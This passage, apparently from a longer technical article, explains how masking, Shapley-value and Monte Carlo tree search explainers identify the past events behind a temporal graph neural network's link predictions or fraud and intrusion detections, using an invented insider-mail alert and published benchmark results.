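# How search-based explainers find the events behind a temporal graph neural network's detections

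## What does it mean to explain a detection on an event graph?

A temporal graph neural network processes records of who interacted with whom and when, such as accounts logging on to machines, customers paying merchants, or editors changing web pages. It takes past interactions as input and computes a score for one further interaction. Depending on how the network was trained, the score estimates either whether that interaction will happen or whether a recorded interaction is part of a fraud or an attack. *GRExplainer* (Li, Wang and Yan, 2025) lists fraud detection, social recommendation and network intrusion detection among the uses of such networks.

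A security analyst who receives an alert about an account gets a score between 0 and 1, without reasons. Hundreds of earlier events may have raised or lowered that score. An explainer is a program that identifies the few events that account for it. "Account for" has at least two reasonable meanings, though, and they can pick out different events. Defining them precisely requires a closer look at the data and at how the network computes its score.

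### Events, targets and candidates

An event graph is a time-ordered list of events, each of which links two nodes at a timestamp. Much of the literature uses the term "continuous-time dynamic graph." An event can also carry features, such as the text of an edit to a Wikipedia page. The usual alternative is a snapshot graph, a series of static graphs that record the network at intervals, such as once an hour. Unlike an event list, snapshots lose the order of events within each interval.

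An event graph lists each interaction between two nodes as a separate event. This matters for explanation because, as *Self-Explainable Temporal Graph Networks* (2024) points out, events between the same pair can differ in importance depending on when they occurred. If an account opens a file once in the morning and once in the afternoon, a network's score may depend on one of these events, both or neither.

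Consider an invented case. An employee's account mails a file to an address outside the company, and a detector raises an alert. A detector here is a temporal graph neural network that has learned to say whether an observed event is anomalous or malicious. The outgoing mail is the target event, meaning the event whose prediction or alert someone wants to explain. The account's earlier record holds five events, in this order:

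- e1: a logon to a colleague's machine
- e2: web browsing
- e3: opening a sensitive file
- e4: a routine approval
- e5: opening the same sensitive file again

These five are the candidate events, the earlier events an explainer may choose from. Real histories are much longer, so explainers cut them down before searching. *Greedy and CoDy* (Qu, Gomm and Färber, 2024) keeps only the 64 most recent events within a fixed number of steps of the target in the graph.

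### From past events to a score

Experiments on explaining event graphs often use two networks, TGAT and TGN. Both consist of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a node's history up to a given time into a vector, the node's embedding at that time. The decoder turns the embeddings of the target event's two nodes into a score.

Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Temporal Graphs*, built TGAT around attention, which is a weighted average whose weights the network computes afresh for each input. Take the employee's account at time $t$, the moment of the outgoing mail. TGAT collects past interactions of the account, each with its own timestamp $t_i < t$, and converts the age of each one, $\Delta t = t - t_i$, into a vector:

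$$\Phi(\Delta t) = \sqrt{1/d}\,[\cos(\omega_1 \Delta t), \sin(\omega_1 \Delta t), \ldots, \cos(\omega_d \Delta t), \sin(\omega_d \Delta t)]$$

Training sets the frequencies $\omega$. Low frequencies separate last week from last month, and high ones separate one minute from the next. Xu and colleagues wanted an encoding in which only the gap between two moments matters, not the clock time. This encoding has that property because the inner product of $\Phi(t_1)$ and $\Phi(t_2)$ is the average of $\cos(\omega_k(t_1 - t_2))$ over the frequencies.

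Next, TGAT joins each time vector to the representation of the neighbouring node (the file, the colleague's machine) and to the features of the interaction. Learned matrices turn the joined vector into a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The account itself, with an age of zero, supplies a query $q$. The attention weight of interaction $i$ is then

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)}$$

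and the sum of all $\alpha_i v_i$ summarises the account's past. A small feed-forward network combines this summary with the account's own features, and the result is the embedding.

One such layer covers the account's direct interactions. With a second layer, the representation of the colleague's machine is computed from that machine's earlier interactions, so an event that did not involve the account can still change the account's score. The number of relevant events grows quickly with each layer. To limit computation, TGAT can sample past interactions, either uniformly or with a preference for recent ones.

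Rossi, Chamberlain and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Graph Networks for Deep Learning on Dynamic Graphs*, added node memory: a vector $s_i$ that the network keeps for node $i$ and updates at every event involving $i$. A new node starts with a vector of zeros. When nodes $i$ and $j$ interact, the network forms a message out of both memories as they stood just before the event, the elapsed time and the features of the event. A recurrent unit, a small network that updates a stored state from new input, then combines the message with the old memory to produce the new one:

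$$s_i(t) = \mathrm{mem}(m_i(t),\, s_i(t^-))$$

After that, the standard version of TGN adds each node's memory to its features and runs an attention layer like TGAT's. Rossi and colleagues therefore describe TGAT as the special case of TGN that has no memory. In their tests on Wikipedia edits, memory raised precision by nearly 4% and made the network about three times slower. It also made a second attention layer unnecessary, since a neighbour's memory already summarises events from further away, whereas TGAT lost more than 10% in average precision without its second layer.

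If the network wrote an event into memory before scoring it, the memory used for scoring would already contain the answer. TGN therefore processes events in batches, 200 at a time in these experiments. Before scoring a batch, it updates memory only with messages from earlier batches, so all events in a batch share the same, slightly outdated memory.

A past event can influence a TGN score as one of the interactions in the attention layer, through a trace it left in some node's memory, or both. An old event that has dropped out of the attention layer can still affect the score through memory. So to find out what TGN would have computed had only e3 happened, an explainer has to delete the other events from the attention layer and also rebuild the memories from e3 alone.

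The decoder comes last. In TGN it is a small network that takes the two embeddings, here those of the account and the outside address, and returns a logit $z$, a single number with no upper or lower limit. The formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the logit into a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so 0 is the natural threshold between the two possible predictions.

### Predicting a link and flagging an event

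Researchers usually train and test these networks on link prediction, where the network uses the history up to time $t$ to predict whether nodes $u$ and $v$ will interact at $t$. This task needs no manual labeling, because the interactions that happened are the positive cases and random pairs of nodes that did not interact can serve as negative cases. *TempME* (Chen and Ying, 2023) uses this method with equal numbers of positive and negative cases.

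Detection starts from an event that has already happened. The account mailed the file, and the detector has to judge whether that email was part of an attack, rather than predict whether the account would send it. Both possible answers concern real events. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Complex Multi-Step Attacks with Explainable Graph Neural Network*, object to applying link-prediction methods to attack alerts because random pairs of nodes that never interacted can't stand in for attacks. Someone has to identify the malicious events in the record, and attacks are rare.

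The same network design can do both link prediction and detection with a different decoder and different labels, and the definitions of an explanation apply to both. But Chen and Ying, Qu and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all developed and tested their explainers on link prediction. Good results on that task show that an explainer can find the events behind a prediction that two nodes will interact, but they don't establish that it can find the events behind a detection that an interaction is an attack.

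### Factual and counterfactual explanations

A post-hoc explainer explains a trained model without changing it. The alternative is to build the explanation into the network from the start, as *Self-Explainable Temporal Graph Networks* does, but this does not help someone who already has a detector in use. Some post-hoc explainers, such as those of Qu and colleagues, use only the model's inputs and outputs.

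To see what such an explainer ought to return, suppose that the detector in the invented case follows a rule simple enough to work out by hand. Its logit on a kept set of events $S$ is

$$f(S) = -2 + 2\,[e_1 \in S] + 4\,[e_3 \in S \text{ or } e_5 \in S] - 1\,[e_4 \in S]$$

where a bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The logon to the colleague's machine adds 2. Opening the sensitive file adds 4, and opening it twice adds no more than opening it once. The routine approval subtracts 1, and the web browsing has no effect. The detector raises an alert when the logit is above 0. Real networks have no such readable rule, which is the reason for having explainers at all.

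| Events kept | Logit | Probability | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1, e2, e3, e4, e5 (full history) | 3 | 0.95 | yes |
| e1, e3 | 4 | 0.98 | yes |
| e3 | 2 | 0.88 | yes |
| e5 | 2 | 0.88 | yes |
| e1 | 0 | 0.50 | no |
| e1, e2, e4, e5 (e3 removed) | 3 | 0.95 | yes |
| e1, e2, e4 (e3 and e5 removed) | −1 | 0.27 | no |
| none | −2 | 0.12 | no |

A factual explanation is a small set of events that preserves the prediction when all other events are removed. In this case a single opening of the file is enough, since e3 or e5 alone gives a logit of 2. The logon e1 alone gives a logit of exactly 0, which raises no alert.

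A counterfactual explanation is a small set of events whose removal changes the prediction. Qu and colleagues write the condition as $p(f(H)) \neq p(f(H \setminus S))$, where $H$ is the full history, $H \setminus S$ is the history without the events in $S$, and $p$ turns a logit into one of the two labels. Removing only e3 or only e5 leaves the alert in place, because the other event remains. Removing both lowers the logit to −1 and cancels the alert. No other pair does this, and every larger counterfactual explanation in the example also contains e3 and e5.

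The same alert therefore has two correct explanations. The factual one is "the account opened the file", since one opening is enough, and the counterfactual one is "the account opened the file both times". A factual explanation gives events that are sufficient for the prediction, while a counterfactual explanation gives events whose removal would change it. An analyst who wants the shortest case for taking the alert seriously needs a factual explanation, and someone who wants to know what would have had to be different needs a counterfactual one. A counterfactual explanation may not exist, because if the logit stayed above 0 on every subset of the history, no removal would cancel the alert.

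Counterfactuals also mean something different for a detector than for a link predictor. Removing the events from a link predictor's input shows that the network would not have predicted the mail without them. For a detector, the mail is sent either way, and the removal shows that the network would have classed it as ordinary.

### Choosing a subset

Without a size limit, both tasks would be trivial or nearly so, because the full history always preserves the prediction and deleting it will often change the prediction. The task is therefore to choose a subset $S$ of the candidates $C$ with at most $K$ events. For factual explanations, Chen and Ying look for the $S$ that maximises the probability of the model's original label when the model receives $S$ alone. This objective comes from the goal of maximising the mutual information between explanation and prediction, which measures how much knowing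 one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the example, $K = 1$ leaves a tie between e3 and e5. With $K = 2$, the best choice is e1 together with either opening of the file, which gives a probability of 0.98. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Network via Quantum-Inspired Evolutionary Algorithm* (Mitani and Sasaki, 2026) instead limits the share of candidates kept in a factual explanation or removed in a counterfactual one.

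Five candidates have $2^5 = 32$ subsets, which a computer can check quickly. Each further candidate doubles the number, so 25 candidates have 33,554,432 subsets. If the network needed a thousandth of a second per subset, checking them all would take more than nine hours for one alert. Qu and colleagues gave one of the explainers in their experiments 30 candidates, which would take twelve days to check at that speed, and gave their own methods 64, which would take about 585 million years. Mitani and Sasaki allow up to 220 candidates, taking the ten closest events for each of the two nodes in the target and ten more for each of those twenty. That makes about $1.7 \times 10^{66}$ subsets.

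Limiting an explanation to a few events reduces these numbers, but the problem remains difficult. There are 68,406 ways to choose at most five events out of 25, but more than 8.3 million if there are 64 events to choose from. An analyst may also have many alerts to review in a day.

Events interact, so testing them one at a time and keeping those with the largest effect can miss important ones, although it takes only one run of the network per candidate. For example, removing e3 or e5 alone leaves the logit unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 4. Xia and colleagues, who introduced T-GNNExplainer in *Explaining Temporal Graph Models through an Explorer-Navigator Framework*, therefore treat the task as combinatorial optimisation, in which each set of events is scored as a whole.

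### Scoring an explanation

What one wants from an explanation is faithfulness, the degree to which it names what the model really used. Nobody can read that off a trained network, so researchers measure fidelity, a family of scores that compare the model's output on the full history with its output after events are kept or removed (a high fidelity score can still mislead about faithfulness). If the original prediction is positive, as with an alert, the two basic versions are

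$$\text{Fid}_{\text{factual}} = f(S) - f(H)$$

$$\text{Fid}_{\text{counterfactual}} = f(H) - f(H \setminus S)$$

If the original prediction is negative, both signs reverse, so higher is better in either case. Chen and Ying compute the factual version with logits or probabilities, depending on the model's output, and Mitani and Sasaki use both versions with probabilities.

In the example, keeping only e3 gives a factual fidelity of 2 − 3 = −1. Keeping e1 and e3 gives 4 − 3 = +1. The logit is higher than with the full history because this set leaves out e4, the approval that lowers it. Removing both openings, e3 and e5, gives a counterfactual fidelity of 3 − (−1) = 4, while removing only e3 gives 0. With probabilities instead of logits, keeping only e3 gives −0.07 and removing e3 and e5 gives 0.68.

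Sparsity is the share of candidate events in the explanation, $|S|/|C|$. It is 0.2 for e3 alone and 0.4 for e3 and e5 together, and lower values mean shorter explanations. (Some authors use the word for the share left out.) Since larger explanations often achieve higher fidelity, a single pair of numbers says little about an explainer, and researchers plot fidelity against sparsity over a range of sizes. The area under this curve condenses the plot into one number, the AUFSC:

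$$\text{AUFSC} = \int_{s_{\min}}^{s_{\max}} \text{Fid}(s)\, ds$$

Here $\text{Fid}(s)$ is the fidelity of the explainer's output at sparsity $s$, averaged over many target events. In the example, the best factual fidelity is −1 with one event and +1 with two or three. Straight lines between these points give an area of 0 from sparsity 0.2 to 0.4 and of 0.2 from 0.4 to 0.6, so the AUFSC over the whole range is 0.2.

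Other scores count only labels and ignore the size of the change. Qu and colleagues report the share of targets for which removing the explanation flips the prediction. Chen and Ying measure how often the explanation alone reproduces the original label, and report the area under that curve for sparsity from 0 to 0.3. They used this measure to test whether TGAT's attention weights could serve as the explanation, without a separate explainer. On five of six datasets, the events with the largest weights scored higher than events picked at random. On the sixth, a network of messages between students, they scored 27, compared with 55 for random events.

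## How do masking methods score past events?

According to *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022), most explainers for static graphs score every edge and keep the edges above a threshold. The same approach works on an event graph if each candidate event gets its own score. The explainer then returns the $K$ highest-scoring candidates without searching the $2^{|C|}$ subsets. Masking methods compute the scores by hiding events from the model and recording how the output changes. They differ in which events they hide together, and in the invented outgoing-mail case this determines whether the two openings of the sensitive file show up at all.

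### Hiding one event at a time

The simplest method, occlusion, hides a single event and leaves the rest of the history in place. The score of event $e_i$ is the resulting drop in the logit:

$$o_i = f(H) - f(H \setminus \{e_i\})$$

Masking takes one run of the model per candidate event, plus one on the full history. For the mail, the full history gives a logit of 3. Without the logon e1, the logit falls to 1, so e1 scores 2. Without the approval e4, it rises to 4, so e4 scores −1. Hiding the web browsing e2, or either opening of the file (e3 or e5) alone, leaves the logit at 3, so these three events score 0.

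A top-two list therefore starts with e1, followed by one of e2, e3 and e5, which are tied. If e2 is chosen, the explanation consists of a logon and some web browsing, which on their own give a logit of 0 and no alert. An analyst reading these scores would conclude that the sensitive file did not contribute to the model's alert.

Xia and colleagues use occlusion, under the name PBONE, as a baseline for T-GNNExplainer. Qu and colleagues use the occlusion score, which they call the local gradient, to decide which events to try first in their search.

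With a network like TGN, the score also depends on how completely the explainer hides the event, since traces of it may remain in node memory. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) argue that T-GNNExplainer and TempME focus on the embedding and decoding stages and do not account for the stage that updates memory.

### Hiding events at random

Random masking hides many events at once. Each run keeps every candidate with probability $p$, independently of the others. The score of an event is the average logit over the runs that kept it, minus the average over the runs that hid it:

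$$r_i = \mathbb{E}[f(S) \mid e_i \in S] - \mathbb{E}[f(S) \mid e_i \notin S]$$

Event e3 now scores 2, because keeping it adds 4 to the logit in runs without e5, which are half of all runs when $p = 1/2$. Event e5 scores 2 for the same reason. The logon still scores 2, the approval −1 and the browsing 0.

These scores are exact averages over all 32 subsets. In a real history, an explainer has to sample subsets, which makes the scores noisy. With 100 random masks, the web browsing score would have a standard error of about 0.4, and reducing that to 0.04 takes 10,000 masks.

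Random masking has found the file, but its top-two list can still be wrong. With e1, e3 and e5 tied at 2, the list may hold e3 and e5, which together give a logit of 2, although e1 and e3 would give 4. The tie occurs only at one value of $p$, because e3 and e5 each score $4(1-p)$. At $p = 0.2$ they score 3.2, and e1 is left off the list. At $p = 0.8$ they score 0.8, so the list holds e1 and one of the openings, which is the best possible pair. As $p$ approaches 1, their scores shrink to 0, as in occlusion. The explanation therefore depends on a setting of the explainer that is unrelated to the detector.

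### Learning the mask

GNNExplainer replaces random masks with a single mask that gradient descent adjusts. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, start from the mutual information between the prediction $Y$ and a subgraph $G_S$. Writing Ent for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the objective is

$$\max_{G_S} \; \mathrm{Ent}(Y) - \mathrm{Ent}(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

The trained model doesn't change, so the first term is a constant, and the task is to find the small subgraph that leaves the model least uncertain. Because there are too many subgraphs to try, Ying and colleagues let every edge be partly present. A matrix $M$ holds one number for each pair of nodes, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The model then runs on the adjacency matrix $A$ multiplied entry by entry with $\sigma(M)$. To explain a predicted label $y$, gradient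 descent minimises

$$-\log P(y \mid A \odot \sigma(M), X)$$

where $X$ holds the node features. One added penalty grows with the size of the mask, and another pushes its entries towards 0 or 1. At the end the explainer drops the low entries and returns the rest.

The derivation treats edges as independent of each other and uses an inequality that holds only for convex functions, but neural networks are not convex. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the optimisation often reaches good solutions anyway. On synthetic graphs with planted patterns that determine the labels, GNNExplainer was up to 43% more accurate than the alternatives.

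A learned mask has one advantage over the averages above, because its entries adjust to each other. Suppose each event in the mail example had its own entry $m_i$, and the file contributed $4(1 - (1-m_3)(1-m_5))$ to the logit. Raising $m_5$ then adds to the logit at a rate of $4(1-m_3)$. Once $m_3$ is close to 1, raising $m_5$ adds almost nothing, and the size penalty drives $m_5$ towards 0. From slightly unequal starting values, the mask tends to keep one opening of the file and discard the other, which leaves room in the explanation for e1.

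The price is a new optimisation for every prediction, and access to the model's gradients. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, remove the first of these costs with PGExplainer, which trains one network to produce masks for all predictions. For a prediction about node $v$, the network reads the embeddings $z$ that the model has already computed and gives the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ the score

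$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_i; z_j; z_v])$$

where MLP stands for a small feed-forward network. During training, PGExplainer turns each score into a random, nearly binary edge weight

$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\big((\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij})/\tau\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The lower the temperature $\tau$, the closer the weights come to 0 or 1. The model runs on the sampled graph, and the training adjusts the small network so that the outputs match the original predictions, over many samples and many instances. After that, a new prediction needs no further training. This small network is a relevance model in the sense used here, and one version of T-GNNExplainer's navigator is in fact the same network in a different role.

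Hamar, Krastev and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework*, reran the T-GNNExplainer experiments on event graphs. The AUFSC values below come from m-krastev's code repository for that study, and higher values are better.

| Model and dataset | Attention weights | PBONE | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGAT, Wikipedia | 0.082 | 0.537 | −0.322 |
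| TGAT, Reddit | −0.115 | 0.347 | 0.210 |
| TGAT, simulated 1 | 0.595 | 0.862 | −0.411 |
| TGAT, simulated 2 | −0.908 | 0.874 | −0.821 |
| TGN, Wikipedia | 0.788 | 0.751 | −0.011 |
| TGN, Reddit | −0.974 | 0.138 | −2.313 |
| TGN, simulated 1 | 0.418 | 0.432 | −0.419 |
| TGN, simulated 2 | −1.457 | −0.616 | −2.179 |

Occlusion beats PGExplainer in all eight rows, even though it misses redundant events. PGExplainer probably loses some accuracy on each target event because it uses one network for all of them, whereas occlusion tests the actual prediction. Redundancy may also matter less in these datasets than in the mail example, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

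### When the same two nodes interact again

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both come from work on static graphs, where two nodes share at most one edge. GNNExplainer's matrix has a single entry for the account and the sensitive file, so the two openings, e3 and e5, share it. The mask can only keep both or drop both, so it can't show that one opening was enough or that one counted for more than the other.

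Pooling events by pair would uncover what occlusion on single events misses, because occlusion would then hide both openings at once and give the file a score of 4. But in a long history, the same entry might cover hundreds of openings, and an analyst would still have to find the few that mattered.

PGExplainer's scoring network has the same problem, because a static graph gives each node one embedding and the formula for $\omega_{ij}$ does not include a timestamp. *X-CBA* (Kaya, Ak and colleagues, 2024) applies PGExplainer to an intrusion detector whose graph has routers as nodes and network flows as edges. The detector represents each flow by joining the vectors of its two end nodes, so two flows in the same direction between the same routers get identical vectors, even if one is routine and the other is part of an attack.

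To work on an event graph, these methods need a mask entry for each event and embeddings that depend on time. Many researchers have instead used static explainers only on snapshots. When Li and colleagues tested GRExplainer, for instance, they used GNNExplainer as the baseline for a snapshot network, and T-GNNExplainer and TempME as baselines for TGAT and TGN.

### Fitting a model to the responses

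In *An Explainer for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2022), He, Vu and colleagues also used snapshots, but they wanted to track dependencies between inputs. They started from Vu and Thai's *PGM-Explainer* (2020), which fits a Bayesian network to a static model's responses. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others.

Their test case was T-GCN, a network that forecasts traffic speeds, on taxi data for 156 roads in Shenzhen in steps of 15 minutes. For each step He and colleagues generated 1,000 perturbed inputs, altering each road's data with probability 0.2. They recorded which roads they had altered and whether each road's forecast changed. They then looked for the Bayesian network $B$ with the highest score on this table of responses $D$:

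$$\mathrm{BIC}(B : D) = \ell(\hat\theta_B : D) - \frac{\log n}{2}\,\mathrm{Dim}(B)$$

The first term, the log-likelihood, measures how well the network fits, and the second penalises networks with many parameters ($n$ is the number of samples). To find lasting patterns, they averaged the score over consecutive steps, subtracted the score of a network without arrows, and searched for the longest periods in which the difference stayed above a threshold.

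The same idea would handle the redundancy among the events behind the mail alert well. The alert disappears exactly when both e3 and e5 are hidden, which happens in about 40 of 1,000 samples with a hiding probability of 0.2. A Bayesian network with arrows from e3 and e5 to the alert fits the responses perfectly, and e1 needs no arrow because hiding it never changes whether there is an alert. The fitted network would therefore identify the two events that form the counterfactual explanation.

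However, He and colleagues perturb only the last snapshot in each input sequence. They compute the hidden state, which carries everything T-GCN retains from earlier steps, from the original data and do not perturb it. Their explanations can therefore show which roads matter given the past, but not which past moments matter. Their evidence is also limited to a case study of selected roads. Li, Yang and colleagues point out in their survey that fitting Bayesian networks takes a lot of computation.

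### Shapley values for events

Random masking needs an arbitrary keep probability. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, does without one. Applied to a prediction, the players are the candidate events and the payoff is the change in the model's output. The Shapley value of $e_i$ is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the events:

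$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{e_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|C|-|S|-1)!}{|C|!}\,\big(f(S \cup \{e_i\}) - f(S)\big)$$

In the mail example, e3 adds 4 if it comes before e5 and nothing if it comes after. Each case happens in half the orders, so e3 gets 2, and so does e5. The logon gets 2, the approval −1 and the browsing 0. The values add up to 5, the difference between the logits of the full history (3) and an empty one (−2).

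These numbers match the random masking scores at $p = 1/2$, but only because the file was opened no more than twice. With a third opening, random masking would score each opening 1, for a total of 3, while the Shapley values would be 4/3 each and still add up to the full 4. Occlusion would score all three 0.

Sussek and Heindorf (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, built an explainer for event graphs on this rule, the Event Explainer. Computing the sum exactly would require every subset, so they use KernelSHAP, an approximation that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. KernelSHAP samples subsets, runs the model on each, and fits a linear function with one coefficient per event to the outputs. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. In the fit, a subset of $s$ out of $n$ events has the weight

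$$w(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)}$$

With five candidate events, a subset of one or four events has a weight of 0.2, and a subset of two or three has a weight of about 0.07. Nearly empty and nearly full subsets get the most weight because they come closest to isolating one event's effect.

To treat an event as absent, Sussek and Heindorf replace it with an average one, because deleting events can cut the graph into disconnected pieces. The average event links the same two nodes but has mean features and a typical time gap. They note a drawback, which is that the replacement preserves the fact that the two nodes interacted. If the detector in the mail example reacted to any contact between the account and the file, replacing e3 would hardly change the logit, and e3 would look unimportant.

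A second method, the Feature Explainer, divides an event's Shapley value among its timestamp, its features and its source node. It does so for only the three highest-ranked events, because it takes about 50 seconds per event. (It also exposed a timestamp fault in a common implementation of TGAT.)

They compared both methods with T-GNNExplainer and TempME on link prediction, averaging over 200 explanations at each sparsity level. Their main fidelity score is $-|\hat y - \hat y_S|$, where $\hat y$ is the model's probability on the full history and $\hat y_S$ its probability on the explanation. The table gives the area under this score's curve over all sparsities, with events outside the explanation deleted. A perfect score is 0, and −0.07 means the probability was off by 7 percentage points on average.

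| Dataset | T-GNNExplainer | TempME | Event Explainer | Feature Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOOC | −0.317 | −0.079 | −0.067 | −0.067 |
| MOOC (TGN) | −0.210 | −0.140 | −0.074 | −0.049 |
| Wikipedia | −0.130 | −0.056 | −0.048 | −0.045 |
| Reddit | −0.227 | −0.082 | −0.084 | −0.082 |

The Event Explainer clearly beats TempME with TGN on MOOC, a dataset of students' interactions with online course pages. Their results are close elsewhere. The Event Explainer needs no training and takes about 1.8 seconds per explanation on Wikipedia. TempME takes 1.1 seconds, but only after several hours of preparation.

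T-GNNExplainer's poor results deserve less weight because Sussek and Heindorf ran it without its trained navigator, and the code they used searches over only 20 randomly chosen events and leaves all others in the history. On the Wikipedia dataset, its smallest explanations still contained about 80% of the events.

The results also depend on the choice of fidelity score. With the signed logit version, which gives higher values to explanations that strengthen the original prediction, T-GNNExplainer leads on Wikipedia with 0.76, while the Event Explainer gets −0.42. This may be partly because the Event Explainer ranks events by the absolute size of their Shapley values. In the mail example, its first four events would be e1, e3, e5 and e4, in some order, and together they reproduce the original logit of 3. Leaving out e4 would raise the logit to 4, which counts as an error under the first score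 but a gain under the signed one.

### Why the best events may not form the best set

Shapley values, occlusion and exact random masking all give equal scores to events with the same effect, so their scores cannot rank the events in the mail example correctly. The best one-event explanation is e3 or e5, so one of these openings would have to rank above e1. The best two-event explanation is e1 plus one opening, so e1 would have to rank above the other. Because e3 and e5 have equal scores, e1 cannot score between them. If both score higher than e1, they are the top two events and together give a logit of 2, while e1 and one opening give 4. If both score lower, the top event is e1, which raises no alert on its own. If all three scores tie, the order is left to chance.

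More samples or a better weighting won't fix this, because the value of an event depends on which events are already in the explanation. Adding e5 raises the logit by 4 when the explanation contains only the logon, but by 0 when it also contains e3. A single score per event has to average over these cases.

An explainer could instead pick one event, score the remaining ones again with that event in place, and repeat. Starting from an empty history, this would choose e3 or e5 first and e1 second, after nine runs of the model on nonempty sets. But it would have trouble with a detector that reacts to two events only in combination, since adding either one first would not raise the score. To find such a pair, an explainer has to score whole sets of events.

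## How does Monte Carlo tree search choose a set of events?

There are usually too many sets of events to score them all, so an explainer has to choose which ones to run the model on. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), best known from programs that play Go, uses the results of earlier trials to choose. It grows a tree of possible moves and spends most of its trials on branches that have scored well, but it also returns to branches it has hardly tried. In an explainer, each move removes one piece of the graph, and a branch ends when the remaining graph is small enough to serve as an explanation.

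### SubgraphX and static graphs

In *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) used MCTS to explain predictions on static graphs. They objected that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer can return scattered edges, and that the importance of a group does not follow from the importance of its parts. Their explainer, SubgraphX, searches only connected subgraphs. The root of its search tree is the whole input graph, and each branch removes one node and its edges. If a removal splits the graph, SubgraphX keeps the largest piece. A path ends when the subgraph shrinks to a chosen size. After 20 paths, SubgraphX returns the best subgraph it has found.

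SubgraphX scores a subgraph by its Shapley value, treating the whole subgraph as one player and each nearby node as a separate player. It draws a random group of nearby nodes, runs the model on that group with and without the subgraph, and records the difference. The score is the average difference over 100 draws. Nodes outside the draw stay in the graph with their features set to zero, because graph networks are highly sensitive to changes in structure.

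Yuan and colleagues timed this on 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms. In their table, fidelity is how much the prediction drops when the explanation is removed.

| Method | Seconds per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 | 0.55 |
| SubgraphX, drawing from all nodes instead of nearby ones | 865.4 | 0.53 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02, after 362 of training | 0.18 |

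Scoring takes most of the time. SubgraphX considers up to 12 removals at each step, and each needs 200 runs of the model, so a single step can take 2,400 runs. With exact Shapley values instead of samples, the search took more than ten hours. In *[Re] On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, Mahlau, Berg and Kayser reimplemented SubgraphX and found it about seven times slower than GNNExplainer. The settings that mattered most were the number of paths and the number of samples per score, and raising either improved quality but took more time.

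Which 12 removals the search considers also affects the result. When SubgraphX tried the nodes with the most connections first, it took 21.5 seconds and reached a fidelity of 0.61. Starting with the least connected nodes took 107 seconds and reached 0.66. Removing a well-connected node probably breaks off a large part of the graph, which shortens the search path but can discard nodes that belong in the best explanation. An explainer for event graphs can lose important events in the same way whenever it uses a shortcut to decide what to remove.

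Yuan and colleagues preferred Shapley values to the model's output on a subgraph alone because they wanted to capture how the subgraph interacts with its surroundings. A factual explanation doesn't always need this. In the outgoing-mail example, the logon e1 and one opening of the sensitive file, e3, treated as a single player, add 6 to the logit when the other opening, e5, is absent and 2 when it is present, an average of 4. The two openings, e3 and e5, treated as a single player, always add 4. Both pairs therefore get the same Shapley score, although the logit is 4 on the first pair alone and 2 on the second.

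Mahlau and colleagues improved the speed and fidelity of SubgraphX by using fidelity itself as the score and starting from a greedy solution. Some gain in fidelity was to be expected, because their search optimised the same measure they used to evaluate it.

### Removing events instead of nodes

Xia and colleagues apply tree search to event graphs in T-GNNExplainer. Each node of the search tree is a set of events to keep, and the root contains all candidate events. Each action removes one event from the set, rather than a graph node or a pair of graph nodes, so the search can drop one opening of the file and keep the other.

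An explorer runs the tree search, and a navigator, a relevance model trained beforehand, determines which events the explorer tries removing first. A rollout is one pass from the root down to a small set of events, followed by an update of the tree's statistics. It consists of selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation.

Selection decides which of the removals already in the tree to follow. For a set $N$ and an event $e$, let $n(N,e)$ be the number of earlier rollouts that removed $e$ from $N$, and $c(N,e)$ the sum of the rewards those rollouts earned. In the form that Liu and colleagues give for their adaptation of T-GNNExplainer, the explorer picks the removal with the highest value of

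$$\frac{c(N,e)}{n(N,e)} + \lambda\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_l n(N,e_l)}}{1+n(N,e)}$$

The fraction on the left is the average reward. The term on the right is a bonus for removals with few trials, and it grows slowly as the other removals at the same set accumulate trials. A larger $\lambda$ makes the search spread its trials more widely. Liu and colleagues call this rule the Upper Confidence Bound applied to Trees. The textbook rule of that name uses the logarithm of the total number of trials, so its bonus grows more slowly.

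Expansion removes one event from the current set and adds the resulting set to the tree. The explorer picks the event with the lowest relevance score among those it has not yet tried removing from the current set. Expansion and selection alternate down the tree until the set reaches the stopping size.

In the simulation step, the explorer computes the final set's reward by running the temporal graph neural network on the events that are left. A program that plays Go may instead need to play random moves to the end of the game. Backpropagation then adds the reward to $c$ and 1 to $n$ for every removal along the path. After all rollouts, the set with the highest reward is the explanation.

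SubgraphX uses almost the same selection rule, but it multiplies the bonus by the score of the subgraph that the removal would produce. This favours promising removals before they have been tried many times. However, SubgraphX must score every possible next subgraph before choosing one, and a negative score turns the bonus into a penalty. T-GNNExplainer avoids both problems by leaving that score out and relying on the navigator for early guidance.

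### Where the relevance scores come from

The navigator is a small network that takes a candidate event and the target event and scores how much the candidate matters. In m-krastev's repository, which builds on the original code, the standard navigator shares its weights with PGExplainer, so it also learns from the model's responses to randomly weighted histories.

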